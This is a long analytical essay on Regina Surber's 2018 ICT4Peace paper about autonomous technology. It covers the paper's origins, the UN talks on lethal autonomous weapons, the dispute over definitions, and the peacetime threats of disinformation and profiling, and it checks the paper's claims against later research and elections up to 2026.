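# Regina Surber's 2018 ICT4Peace paper on autonomous technology, autonomous weapons and peacetime threats

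## How the paper came to be written, 2014 to February 2018

*Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Regina Surber, is a policy paper about the dangers of autonomous technology (AT). Surber uses the term for software or machines that change their behaviour during operation in response to unanticipated events, with little or no human involvement. She argues that the UN's talks on autonomous weapons dealt with only part of the danger, since the same technology can damage a society at peace without being made into a weapon. She wanted the UN to also address machine-made disinformation, automated profiling of suspects and algorithmic control of citizens, the "peace time threats" of her title.

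### Surber, ICT4Peace and the Zurich Hub

The ICT4Peace Foundation, which published the paper, is a Swiss body that works on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and on the use of information technology for peace. Its founder and president, Daniel Stauffacher, wrote the foreword to a collection of Surber's work, *Ethical and Political Perspectives on Emerging Digital Technologies* (2022). He says the foundation noticed her in 2016 because of her concern for human rights and the ethics of AI, and that she then encouraged it to take its early work on autonomous weapons further.

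Surber came to the subject from philosophy and human rights work. According to an invitation to one of her lectures (ICT4Peace, 2017), she studied legal philosophy and political science in Zurich and Geneva, spent a period with Human Rights Watch in Switzerland, and worked for NGOs in Madagascar and Cameroon. The University of Zurich's repository files her paper under philosophy, which fits because the paper spends several pages on what the word "autonomy" means. She had also written about cyber conflict for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Zurich daily. In October 2016 she and Stauffacher published an article on terrorists' use of the internet, and in February 2017 she argued for binding limits on cyberattacks by states.

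The other name on the cover is the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology (ZHET), a discussion forum that ICT4Peace launched in October 2016 with partners at ETH Zurich (the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology) and several Zurich foundations. It was meant to bring together experts in machine learning and robotics, ethicists, specialists in the law of war and human rights, and people from government and business. Surber helped to found it and Stauffacher was president of both bodies, so the two names aren't independent endorsements. In the spring of 2019, Surber wrote in *Managing the risks and rewards of emerging technologies* (2019) that the foundation had been researching emerging technologies for two and a half years, which puts the start of that research in the autumn when the hub opened.

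### The weapons and the two bodies of law

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that use sensors and software to search for, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A landmine also kills without a person firing it, but experts usually class it as automated rather than autonomous because it does one fixed thing when set off.

States had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons in 2018, and Surber collects several different ones. The US Department of Defense, in a 2012 directive, defined them only by whether they can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross defined them by autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Human Rights Watch distinguished weapons that a supervising human can override from those that no human can, but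 it counted the supervised kind as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited. A missile defence system like Israel's Iron Dome, which Surber gives as an example of autonomy, could meet one of these definitions but not another.

Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries because they would keep working when communication links fail, operate at longer range and for longer periods, need fewer people and react faster than any operator. They would also spare soldiers' lives, and some argue that a machine without fear or vengefulness would do less harm overall. Surber weighs these arguments against the worry that humans may be unable to predict whom a weapon will attack or to explain afterwards why it did. She also raises concerns about malfunctions and self-organising swarms, and the moral objection to letting a machine "decide" to kill.

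Much of Surber's argument depends on the difference between two bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It permits killing enemy fighters but requires attackers to distinguish them from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. Surber doubts that LAWS could meet these requirements, and she adds that it may be unclear who is responsible for an attack when they fail. International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals from states in peace as well as war, and it is much stricter about force. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may not shoot a suspect who poses none. A forum focused on IHL will therefore tend to leave out policing, where the stricter rules apply.

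### How the question reached Geneva

The forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms control treaty in force since 1983. Its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, booby-traps, incendiary weapons and those that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Surber's list of the protocols leaves out the one on blinding lasers, which states agreed to ban before any army had used them in war. Righetti (2018) counted 125 parties to the treaty.

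The subject could have been taken up outside the CCW. Surber remarks in a footnote that the first international reference to autonomy in weapons came from a human rights official, Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, and she finds it odd that the later debate rested almost entirely on IHL. Angela Kane, who was the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs when Heyns was reporting, gives part of the explanation in a conference piece, the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). She recalls pressing member states to move the matter from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, "where I felt it clearly belonged". Sixteen countries then spoke there in favour of taking it to the CCW. The narrowness that Surber criticises was therefore at least partly deliberate, and there was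 a reason for it, since disarmament diplomats are the people who negotiate limits on weapons.

In 2013 the parties to the CCW decided by consensus to hold yearly informal talks on LAWS, starting in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a UN working group of state representatives, held the first formal meeting in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017. Its mandate was to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS. The delegates discussed whether such weapons could be legal under IHL, who would be responsible for their use, how to define them, and whether new norms were needed. By then 22 states supported a ban, according to a list by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that Surber cites. The group did not agree on a political declaration or a path towards a treaty. According to Surber, the only common ground was a general willingness to continue the talks in 2018.

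### From a lecture to a forty-page paper

On the day that meeting opened, Surber gave a one-hour seminar in Zurich, in the offices of Dirk Helbing, an ETH professor who studies the effects of digital technology on society. The invitation listed the main difficulties of the UN discussion and two subjects missing from it, autonomous cyber weapons and autonomous weapons in law enforcement. It did not mention disinformation or profiling. ICT4Peace (2017) attributes those themes to the lecture on its page about the event, but the summary there is poor evidence of what she said that afternoon. It describes the five-day Geneva meeting in the past tense and matches, almost line for line, a text she finished two weeks later.

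That text, Surber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is dated 27 November. It has five pages and fifteen footnotes, and already contains the core of the later paper. Surber complains that states lack a definition of LAWS and that the talks leave out cyber weapons and policing. She sets out all three peacetime threats and closes with three broader arguments: that the public should have a say over code that affects basic rights, that we should not describe machines in words made for humans, and that autonomous systems might become a rival "species".

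She next presented the material in Zurich, at an event of the network SwissCognitive hosted by the media company Ringier. ICT4Peace's page on the talk dates it 16 January 2017, which must be a slip for 2018. The same page refers back to the ETH lecture of November 2017, and both the 2022 collection and ICT4Peace's *Policy Briefs, Recorded Talks and OP-EDs on AI, Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2025) put the talk in January 2018. The Ringier talk included a warning about links between AI and biotechnology and a call for the UN to develop one comprehensive position on the risks of new technologies, neither of which was in the November text. The corrected date makes these additions a step towards the full paper rather than early ideas that she dropped and later revived.

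Two publications followed on 21 February 2018. In *Autonomous technology* (2018), a commentary of about two pages in the NZZ, Surber put the case to Swiss readers. She argued, more sharply than in the paper, that the public debate about killer robots might die down too early because people could assume that diplomats in Geneva had the matter in hand. She also proposed Zurich, with its university and its Google, IBM and Disney offices, as a natural place to hold the wider debate.

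The full paper came out the same day, with 24 pages of text, a 16-page annex and 123 footnotes. ICT4Peace noted in its announcement that the GGE would meet again in April, so delegates had a couple of months to read it. Most of the chapters developed from material in the November text.

| Part of the full paper | In the text of November 2017 | Added by February 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapters 2–3, AI and AT | A one-sentence definition of AI | Two senses of "AI", an explanation of deep learning, a long analysis of "autonomy" |
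| Chapter 4, LAWS | A short description | Rival definitions, military advantages, legal and moral objections |
| Chapter 5, the UN talks | No agreed definition; policing left out | Three more criticisms |
| Chapter 6, other ways to make weapons of AT | Cyber weapons | Biotechnology and other emerging technologies |
| Chapter 7, peacetime threats | All three | Fake images and voices, machine bias |
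| Chapter 8, reasons for a wider debate | All three arguments | Open source code, forecasts of human-level AI, brain implants and gene editing |
| Chapter 9, conclusion | Nothing | Eight recommendations |
| Annex | Nothing | Existing ethics guidelines for AI and robotics |

Surber revised some of the passages she reused from her November text. In November she wrote of mass disinformation "guided entirely by autonomous intelligent agents"; in February she dropped "entirely" and replaced "autonomous intelligent agents" with "AT". She also changed her description of global economic and environmental trends from a "high risk to humanity" to a risk. Her position on definitions changed more. In November she treated the lack of precise terms as a defect that better technical understanding would help to correct. In February she advised the GGE against pressing for a definition at all, advice that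 depends on the new analysis of autonomy.

There are also signs of haste. In one footnote she sends the reader to a section 3.1.5, which does not exist, and in another to a section 6.2 for what seems to be the discussion of language in 8.2. Both look like leftovers from an earlier arrangement of the chapters. The annex has a similar problem. Surber promises eleven lists of principles in her introduction, and ICT4Peace repeated the figure in its announcement and kept it in the 2022 reprint. The annex itself opens by announcing six lists on AI and four on robotics, and a count of the entries gives the same total of ten:

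- on AI, the Future of Life Institute, the Association for Computing Machinery, the engineers' association IEEE, IBM, DeepMind and Microsoft;
- on robotics, the British research funder EPSRC, the RoboLaw project, the European Robotics Research Network, and a study of civil law rules for the European Parliament.

The total comes to eleven if EPSRC's five principles and its seven "high-level messages" count as separate lists, but nothing in the paper suggests that Surber counted them that way. Four of the ten entries (IEEE, RoboLaw, the robotics network and the parliamentary study) set out no principles and give only a short description and a link.

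### What the paper rests on

Surber collected no data. She worked from academic literature, UN and Red Cross documents, press reports and two personal interviews. Her chapter on the law of autonomous weapons could draw on treaty texts, UN papers and articles by specialists such as Heyns. The chapter on peacetime threats, which she calls the thematic core of the paper, has much thinner support. Eight of its thirteen footnotes cite only journalism, from the BBC and the *Guardian* to technology sites like Futurism and ExtremeTech. This is understandable because the developments were only months old, but it means that several claims about what the technology could do come second-hand from reporters.

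The dates on which she consulted her web sources show how quickly she expanded the short text. She consulted the sources for its passages in late November 2017, and most of those for the new material between 31 January and 17 February 2018, four days before publication. She interviewed Helbing on 9 February and Patrick Burkhalter on 14 February. Burkhalter is her source for how deep learning works and, with an article in *MIT Technology Review*, for the claim that no human can understand why such a system produces its output.

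Helbing's part was much larger. Twelve of the 123 footnotes cite him, eight of them for the interview, and he co-wrote the working paper behind the third peacetime threat, the use of algorithms to ration scarce resources among citizens. He often appears in the text only as "some experts". For the claim that "some experts" see a moral duty not to create an invasive artificial species, Surber cites Helbing's comments in the discussion after her lecture in his offices and a BBC report on Stephen Hawking. She also writes that some experts apply the word "autonomous" to processes for which humans cannot or do not want to bear responsibility, an idea on which her own account of autonomy depends heavily. Her only source for this is the interview with Helbing.

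## The paper's account of autonomy and the gaps in the UN weapons talks

### Four uses of the word "autonomous"

Surber compares four uses of the word "autonomous". One is Helbing's idea that people call a process autonomous when they cannot or do not want to answer for its results. The loosest covers anything a machine does without a human stepping in, such as a toaster ejecting a slice of bread. In this sense, the word means only "automatic" and applies to mechanical devices as well as software.

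Surber's definition of autonomous technology relies on a stricter sense of "autonomy", which requires the system to adapt to unanticipated events. Her examples are a self-driving car in a traffic jam, a therapy chatbot answering someone who has had a disastrous day, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepting a missile. Other writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so a toaster has a little and a weapon that nobody can override has a lot. Surber replies that a scale reflects the disagreement about the word without resolving it. That seems fair, since someone still has to decide what the scale measures.

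Surber prefers to tie the word "autonomy" to responsibility because of its history in philosophy. Personal autonomy is the capacity to decide for oneself and follow a course of action, which makes a person responsible for what she does. Moral autonomy, an idea from Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to understand the moral law and give it to oneself. Surber suspects that the Kantian sense has encouraged premature talk of robots that behave ethically. She thinks the personal sense does carry over to machines, because people borrowed the word to suggest that a machine governs itself, which gives its makers and users an excuse to avoid responsibility for unwanted outcomes. She adds that none of this is inevitable, since programmers choose whether to write software with that potential.

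### The argument over a definition

Surber concludes that the GGE should stop pressing for a definition. A technical definition, with measurable features and degrees, would direct attention to the properties of machines and away from people giving up control over their own tools. It would also date quickly, because a list of features such as learning or pursuing a goal would describe only the technology of the day. She concedes that an agreed definition might help the GGE produce something, perhaps a code of conduct, but she would prefer binding principles for AI research that allow developers to build only what humans can control.

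States can't ban or restrict weapons, though, unless they can tell which ones the agreement covers. Surber's alternative has the same problem, since "controllable" is no clearer than "autonomous" and an inspector would need to know what it meant.

In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) found twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The United Kingdom counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which Taddeo and Blanchard thought no system of the time could do. The British government could therefore say that it had no plans to acquire such weapons without limiting anything it was likely to build. France required a total absence of human supervision and said that no such weapons existed yet. China required, among other criteria, that nobody could stop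 the weapon once it had started, so the ban it supported would not cover weapons that people could still stop. Thirty states had endorsed a ban by August 2020, but they had not agreed on what it should cover.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, likewise say that governments and companies choose definitions to suit their interests. They quote evidence given to a British parliamentary committee that defence firms play up the autonomy of their products in marketing and play it down at the UN.

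Surber could cite some of this as support, since the British and French definitions did roughly what she feared. They drew attention to imaginary machines and away from the control that people were already handing over to existing ones. But governments wrote these definitions while the GGE had none, so leaving the word undefined at the GGE does not prevent the problem.

Taddeo and Blanchard suggest a better definition, in which an autonomous weapon can at least change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and identify, select or attack a target, without another agent's direct intervention. The ability to learn, which they describe as rewriting the rules by which the weapon changes state, is optional. They deliberately leave human control out of the definition and treat it as a way of using the weapon. A fully autonomous weapon can therefore still operate under meaningful human control,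 and diplomats can ask how much control they want whatever the machine is capable of. This is very close to the question Surber wanted them to ask, and they can ask it without giving up on a definition. The drawback from her point of view is that the definition covers only physical force against people or objects, so it leaves out cyber weapons.

Surber's preferred meaning of "autonomous" is much too wide for a treaty. In chapter 6 she says that any intentionally harmful use of technology may count as an autonomous weapon if nobody can trace the harm back to a human "trigger". A crude computer virus by an unknown author would qualify even if it did the same thing on every machine, while a drone that picked its own targets might not if a commander signed for the launch. The virus would also stop being an autonomous weapon once the police found its author. Her account works well as a warning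 about how people use the word, but it describes a failure of accountability and can't be used to identify a class of weapons.

### Iron Dome and deep learning

Surber writes that deep learning, in which layered software learns patterns from large amounts of data, is at the core of AT and makes the behaviour in her examples possible. Iron Dome doesn't fit this description. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that air defence systems generally identify threats by two simple criteria, trajectory and velocity, and that their operating principle hasn't changed since the Mark 56, invented in the Second World War. Iron Dome calculates where a rocket is likely to land and uses the result to determine whether to intercept it. An operator either approves each launch or supervises the system and can abort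 an attack. *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, also describes Iron Dome as acting within pre-programmed parameters. It is doubtful that Iron Dome passes Surber's test of reacting to unanticipated events, since its designers anticipated incoming rockets.

The example matters because Surber uses deep learning to explain why humans lose control, on the grounds that nobody can reconstruct why the software did what it did. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defence systems, found that people had lost control over much simpler machines. As designers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. They had too little time to question the system's recommendations, and their job was minimal but "impossibly complex". Bode and Watts listed machine learning under potential future systems. Surber was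 therefore right that people were gradually giving up control, but in the air defence systems of the time the causes were mainly speed, complexity and the division of labour between operator and machine.

Keeping a human in charge isn't a complete answer either. SIPRI cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a descending warplane and fired. The crew had the right information, made the decision and were clearly responsible, so the disaster would not count as a case of autonomy in Surber's preferred sense.

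### Five criticisms of the Geneva talks

Surber's first complaint about the CCW talks is that states had not agreed on what LAWS or autonomy are, or on whether such weapons already existed. This complaint is in tension with her advice, in the same passage, not to press for a definition.

Her second complaint is that states don't like to reveal what they are able to develop, so nobody can learn properly from weapons that already have some autonomy. The evidence supports her here. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, but it had too little information on their rules of engagement to compare them in detail. Bode and Watts had to work from open sources, and their first recommendation is that states make their operating practices public.

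She also objects that the GGE's mandate leaves out misuse by non-state actors. Her example is an attack by more than a dozen drones on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, for which Russia blamed Turkish-backed rebels. Surber calls the drones autonomous but gives no evidence that they chose targets or adapted to anything, and a drone that flies to set coordinates would only be automated. The legal gap is narrower than she suggests. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to civil wars, and if the state concerned has accepted it, it binds every party to the conflict, including rebels. The CCW still doesn't cover terrorist attacks outside an armed conflict.

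The fourth criticism is that the treaty dates from an age of physical weapons. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one differ in their software rather than their casing, and Surber doubts that a forum for mines and incendiaries can deal with something so "formless". But the treaty does allow for new technology. In 1995 the parties added a fourth protocol, missing from Surber's list, that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers.

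The ban on blinding lasers is a limited precedent for autonomous weapons. A blinding laser has one recognisable purpose, so the drafters could define it narrowly and leave other military lasers alone, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Russia made a similar argument in a 2017 paper that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, accepting that preventive bans had precedents but calling LAWS "a by far more complex and wide class of weapons". Russia was arguing against restrictions, but the difference is real, and it is the best support for Surber's point. The comparison also counts against her advice on definitions, because the laser ban depends on a precise one.

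Surber offers little support for her related claim that the GGE may be unable to understand the technology. She doesn't discuss the participants' expertise, and Bode and Watts cite a presentation that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave to a panel on technology at the November 2017 meeting.

The last criticism, that the CCW covers war but not policing, is the strongest. Surber expects police to adopt military technology, as they often have before. Once autonomous weapons had proved useful in war, police forces would want them for crowd control or hostage situations, although in her view IHRL would prohibit their use there. Her claim that police already use such weapons is weaker. She cites a small armed Israeli robot, pepper-spraying drones bought by Indian police and a drone marketed for darting wildlife, without showing that any of them selects its own targets. The legal argument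 doesn't depend on these examples, because even a comprehensive treaty on autonomous weapons in war could leave police free to use the same weapons at a demonstration as far as that treaty was concerned.

### Cyber operations and links with other technologies

The delegates in Geneva were discussing machines that move and shoot, but Surber points out that software can also act entirely within computer networks. It could find an opponent's weak points, support military decisions and respond faster than any person, and it could be much cheaper than conventional force. Her main example is MonsterMind, an American programme that *Wired* reported on in 2014. It would watch internet traffic for patterns that indicate an attack and automatically block it, which people in the field call a "kill". MonsterMind as she describes it is defensive, so it is evidence that governments were interested in automating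 cyber operations, but not that they had autonomous cyber weapons.

Her point about institutions is better. Five UN expert groups had discussed cyber security since 2004, and she credits them with confirming that international law applies in cyberspace and with recommending norms for states. The experts on LAWS were dealing with the same underlying technology, but the two sets of talks barely overlapped. She doesn't mention that the fifth cyber group ended in June 2017 without agreeing on a report, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applied. Combining the subjects would have closed a gap between the forums, but it could also have brought that dispute into the weapons talks.

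Her other route to weaponization is more speculative. Someone might build an autonomous system to control a harmful process from another field, and she names biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and 5G radiation. She admits that no such combinations existed and says she is raising the subject early to prompt research and debate. She mostly discusses biotechnology, worrying that cheaper tools and wider access to genetic information could make biological weapons easier to develop. She connects this to AT only at the end, in one sentence based on her interview with Helbing, which says that autonomous systems could spread pathogens.

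Surber's inclusion of 5G is hard to defend. Her only source on it is a 2016 *Los Angeles Times* article about early data showing slightly more tumours in male rats exposed to mobile phone radiation. At most, that justifies studying the safety of phones. Surber doesn't explain how anyone would turn a phone network into a weapon, or what an autonomous system would contribute. Yet she repeats 5G in her conclusion and first recommendation, beside AI and biotechnology, and a sceptical diplomat might distrust the rest of the list because of it.

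### Human words for machines

Surber thinks the whole debate assumes that humans and machines differ only in degree, and that describing machines with words like "learning", "intelligence" and "decisions" makes the assumption hard to notice. She argues against it in two ways. First, AI research began as an attempt to understand the brain by modelling it, but science still can't fully explain what happens in a brain when a person decides something, so the comparison between brains and machines remains a hypothesis. Second, people name software after its purpose rather than its structure, but a program that replaces a human decision-maker doesn't necessarily make decisions itself. People who forget this say that machines decide better than humans, which overrates the machine and may devalue the person.

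The British definition of autonomy shows that the worry about human words has practical consequences. By requiring that a weapon "understand" intent, the government set a standard under which real weapons didn't count as autonomous. But avoiding human words doesn't by itself make anyone more responsible. In 2018 Israel told the GGE, in a statement that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, that nobody should regard LAWS as "deciding" anything, because humans always decide. This is almost exactly Surber's point about language, but Israel used it to suggest that there was less to worry about.

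Surber finds it difficult to follow her own advice. She proposes "artefact with cognitive functions" in place of "intelligent agent", but "cognitive" also describes minds. The phrase "autonomous intelligent agents", from her shorter 2017 text, still appears in the passages on cyber operations, disinformation and scarce resources. Her definition of AI has a deeper problem. Researchers at the Swiss lab IDSIA had condensed about seventy definitions of intelligence into a general ability to achieve goals in many environments. Surber objects that measuring people and machines by one standard could devalue people, so she defines AI by its resemblance to human reasoning, learning and planning, which again compares machines with people.

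### The "artificial species" and the expert survey

In the next part of the paper, Surber warns that humans will soon no longer be the only "intelligent system" on the planet capable of autonomous action. Autonomous systems might disrupt society or endanger humanity as a species, and she reports the view that there is a moral duty not to create an "invasive artificial species". This wording is surprising because she has just warned against describing machines in human terms.

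The two positions can be reconciled. A machine might be dangerous because of what it does, whether or not anything in it resembles thought, just as a virus can kill without thinking. Surber doesn't make this argument. In her conclusion, she says instead that we have a duty to preserve the assumption of human distinctiveness by limiting technologies that could challenge it. But if machines can't reproduce what is distinctive about people, no technology threatens the assumption, and if they can, limiting the technology would only protect a false belief. Appealing to this duty weakens the case for preventing dangerous systems.

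Surber supports the warning with a survey of experts that Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied, so her description of the survey as recent and based on 550 expert opinions needs correcting. The figures she takes from it are accurate. Respondents thought it more likely than not that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040–2050, and 90% likely by 2075. They put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that at 75%, and the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31%.

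The 170 were not an even sample of the field. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were committed to pursuing human-level AI. Only 29 came from the list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The difference shows in the answers:

| Group | Replies | Year by which the chance reaches 50% (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
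| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |

Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether sceptics had avoided their survey. They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which showed no sign of bias but were far too few to rule it out. They also stressed that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions, a caution that Surber leaves out. Later surveys produced different dates for even odds of human-level machines. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which was available when Surber wrote, put the date in the early 2060s, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put it at 2047.

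## The peacetime threats it described and what has happened since

Chapter 7, which is only about three pages long, describes three threats. For each, Surber starts from a technology that existed in early 2018, such as social media bots or cameras that recognise faces, and extends it to one that didn't exist at the time.

### Disinformation

Surber's first worry is software that produces false news and manipulative comments by itself. She means news sites that automatically publish invented stories, and social bots, which are social media accounts run by a program. She writes that deceptive bots already outnumber truthful ones and cost almost nothing.

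Her source for this is a press interview with Oliver Bendel, an information systems specialist. Its German headline means roughly that lying bots do more good than harm. Surber gives no count of either kind of bot, so the claim rests on one expert's impression. She also doesn't explain what makes a bot deceptive, so it's unclear whether one that posts accurate weather forecasts under a stolen photograph would qualify.

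She also expects AI to generate different information for each person, so that people no longer share a reference point. Her example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that built psychological profiles of voters. A month after the paper came out, newspapers revealed that the company had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

Tailoring messages to individuals seems to matter less for persuasion than many people feared. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured participants' agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and compared the results with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. Giving the model information about the participant,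 such as their age, party and existing opinion, added 0.43 percentage points to the effect on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive.

When models made more factual claims, they often made more false ones. For example, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it persuaded people no better.

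Surber's point about cost holds up well. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and had a second model choose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, at least matching the effect of a much larger commercial system. The experiment doesn't test her worry about a common reference point, since people could come to accept different facts even if no single chatbot changed any of their views very much.

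*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare, but in text conversations about UK policy, AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought the other side had lied.

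When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These experiments measure AI's effect on paid volunteers who agreed to a conversation. In the first of the 2026 experiments, participants talked for a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from ordinary voters, so an effect that is large in the experiment could still be small in an election.

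Surber discusses faking images with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another tries to spot the fakes. Relying on an article from the technology site Futurism, she writes that people already couldn't tell the resulting images and videos from real ones. She also cites a BBC report on Project Voco, a prototype Adobe never released, which could insert new words into a voice recording. She probably overstated what the tools of the time could do, especially with video, but her forecast was broadly right. By 2025, an ordinary user could easily make a photorealistic fake.

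In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the six days around the vote. It flagged 5.9% of them as AI-made. Just under half of the flagged images were benign or unrelated to politics. On X, AI-made images drew 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones drew only 0.1%.

Those figures have limits. The detector missed about a fifth of the fakes in a test set, and the study didn't cover video or voice. To reduce spam, the researchers left out posts by X users with fewer than 100 followers, which may have removed some of the bots Surber worried about. Realistic fake news pictures were less common, but they drew more views than most other kinds of political fake.

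In the United States, political campaigns themselves have used generative AI. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, examined websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates. Detectable AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, and campaigns that used it often didn't disclose it. State laws on deceptive AI content made little difference, although candidates in federal races used modestly less where such laws existed. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites figures from the journalism institute Poynter that put spending on these ads at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

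There is little sign that this money changed the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported on a midterm in which Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won his Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence, since nobody knows how he would have done without the fakes, but it is consistent with findings from earlier elections. The Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*.

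Rafferty (2026), in *Scripps News poll*, reported an October 2026 survey in which 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. This suggests a loss of confidence, but it doesn't measure deception, because people who never noticed a fake couldn't report it, and those who did notice may have corrected their view before voting. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, consulted experts who feared that voters would start to doubt real footage too. Surber had anticipated this problem in a different setting, warning that courts might have to stop accepting recordings as evidence.

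An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 comes closest to the automated fake news Surber described. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized outlets, and that some legitimate outlets published them. People chose the targets and ran the operation, so ChatGPT was a writing tool rather than an autonomous agent.

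### Profiling

The second threat is that police could let software decide who is a criminal or likely to become one. Surber cites press reports that Russia and China had connected facial recognition to public cameras to track suspects and dissidents. She warns that poor sensors and incomplete or noisy data could lead the software to classify innocent people as criminals or likely criminals.

Surber's best argument here, taken from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, is that using software to search a whole population for likely offenders treats everyone as a possible offender, and so reverses the presumption of innocence. Strictly speaking, the presumption protects a defendant at trial, and police have always suspected people before they could prove anything. But a risk score can affect how police treat someone long before any trial, and that person may have no way to find out about the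 score or challenge it.

Something like this happened in Chicago, where in 2013 the police began listing the people they thought most likely to be involved in gun violence. In *Predictions Put into Practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) compared the 426 people on the first list with similar people who weren't on it. The list was supposed to help prevent violence, but the people on it were just as likely as the others to become victims of a shooting, and more likely to be arrested for one, probably because officers used the list to look for suspects.

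Surber also explains that software trained on past human behaviour can learn human prejudice. Her examples, which have little to do with policing, include Google's search suggestions and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught within a day to post Nazi slogans. She reports that "some experts" consider bias a more urgent danger than autonomous weapons, citing an article about the views of John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI.

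Stronger evidence on facial recognition came from a US government laboratory. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In many algorithms, the rate was highest for people of African or East Asian origin. Some of the algorithms for searching large databases had gaps too small to detect, so the gaps weren't inevitable.

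The best-known error followed a theft from a Detroit shop in 2018. Police ran a blurred still from a security camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who had not been at the shop, as a possible match. They arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based on a facial recognition match alone.

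His case wasn't unique. In the *Washington Post* investigation *Arrested by AI*, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. They also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence against them. Surber feared a process that humans couldn't control, but the harm in these cases came mostly from people trusting a fallible tool too much. Officers could have checked an alibi or compared the suspect with the picture, and often they didn't.

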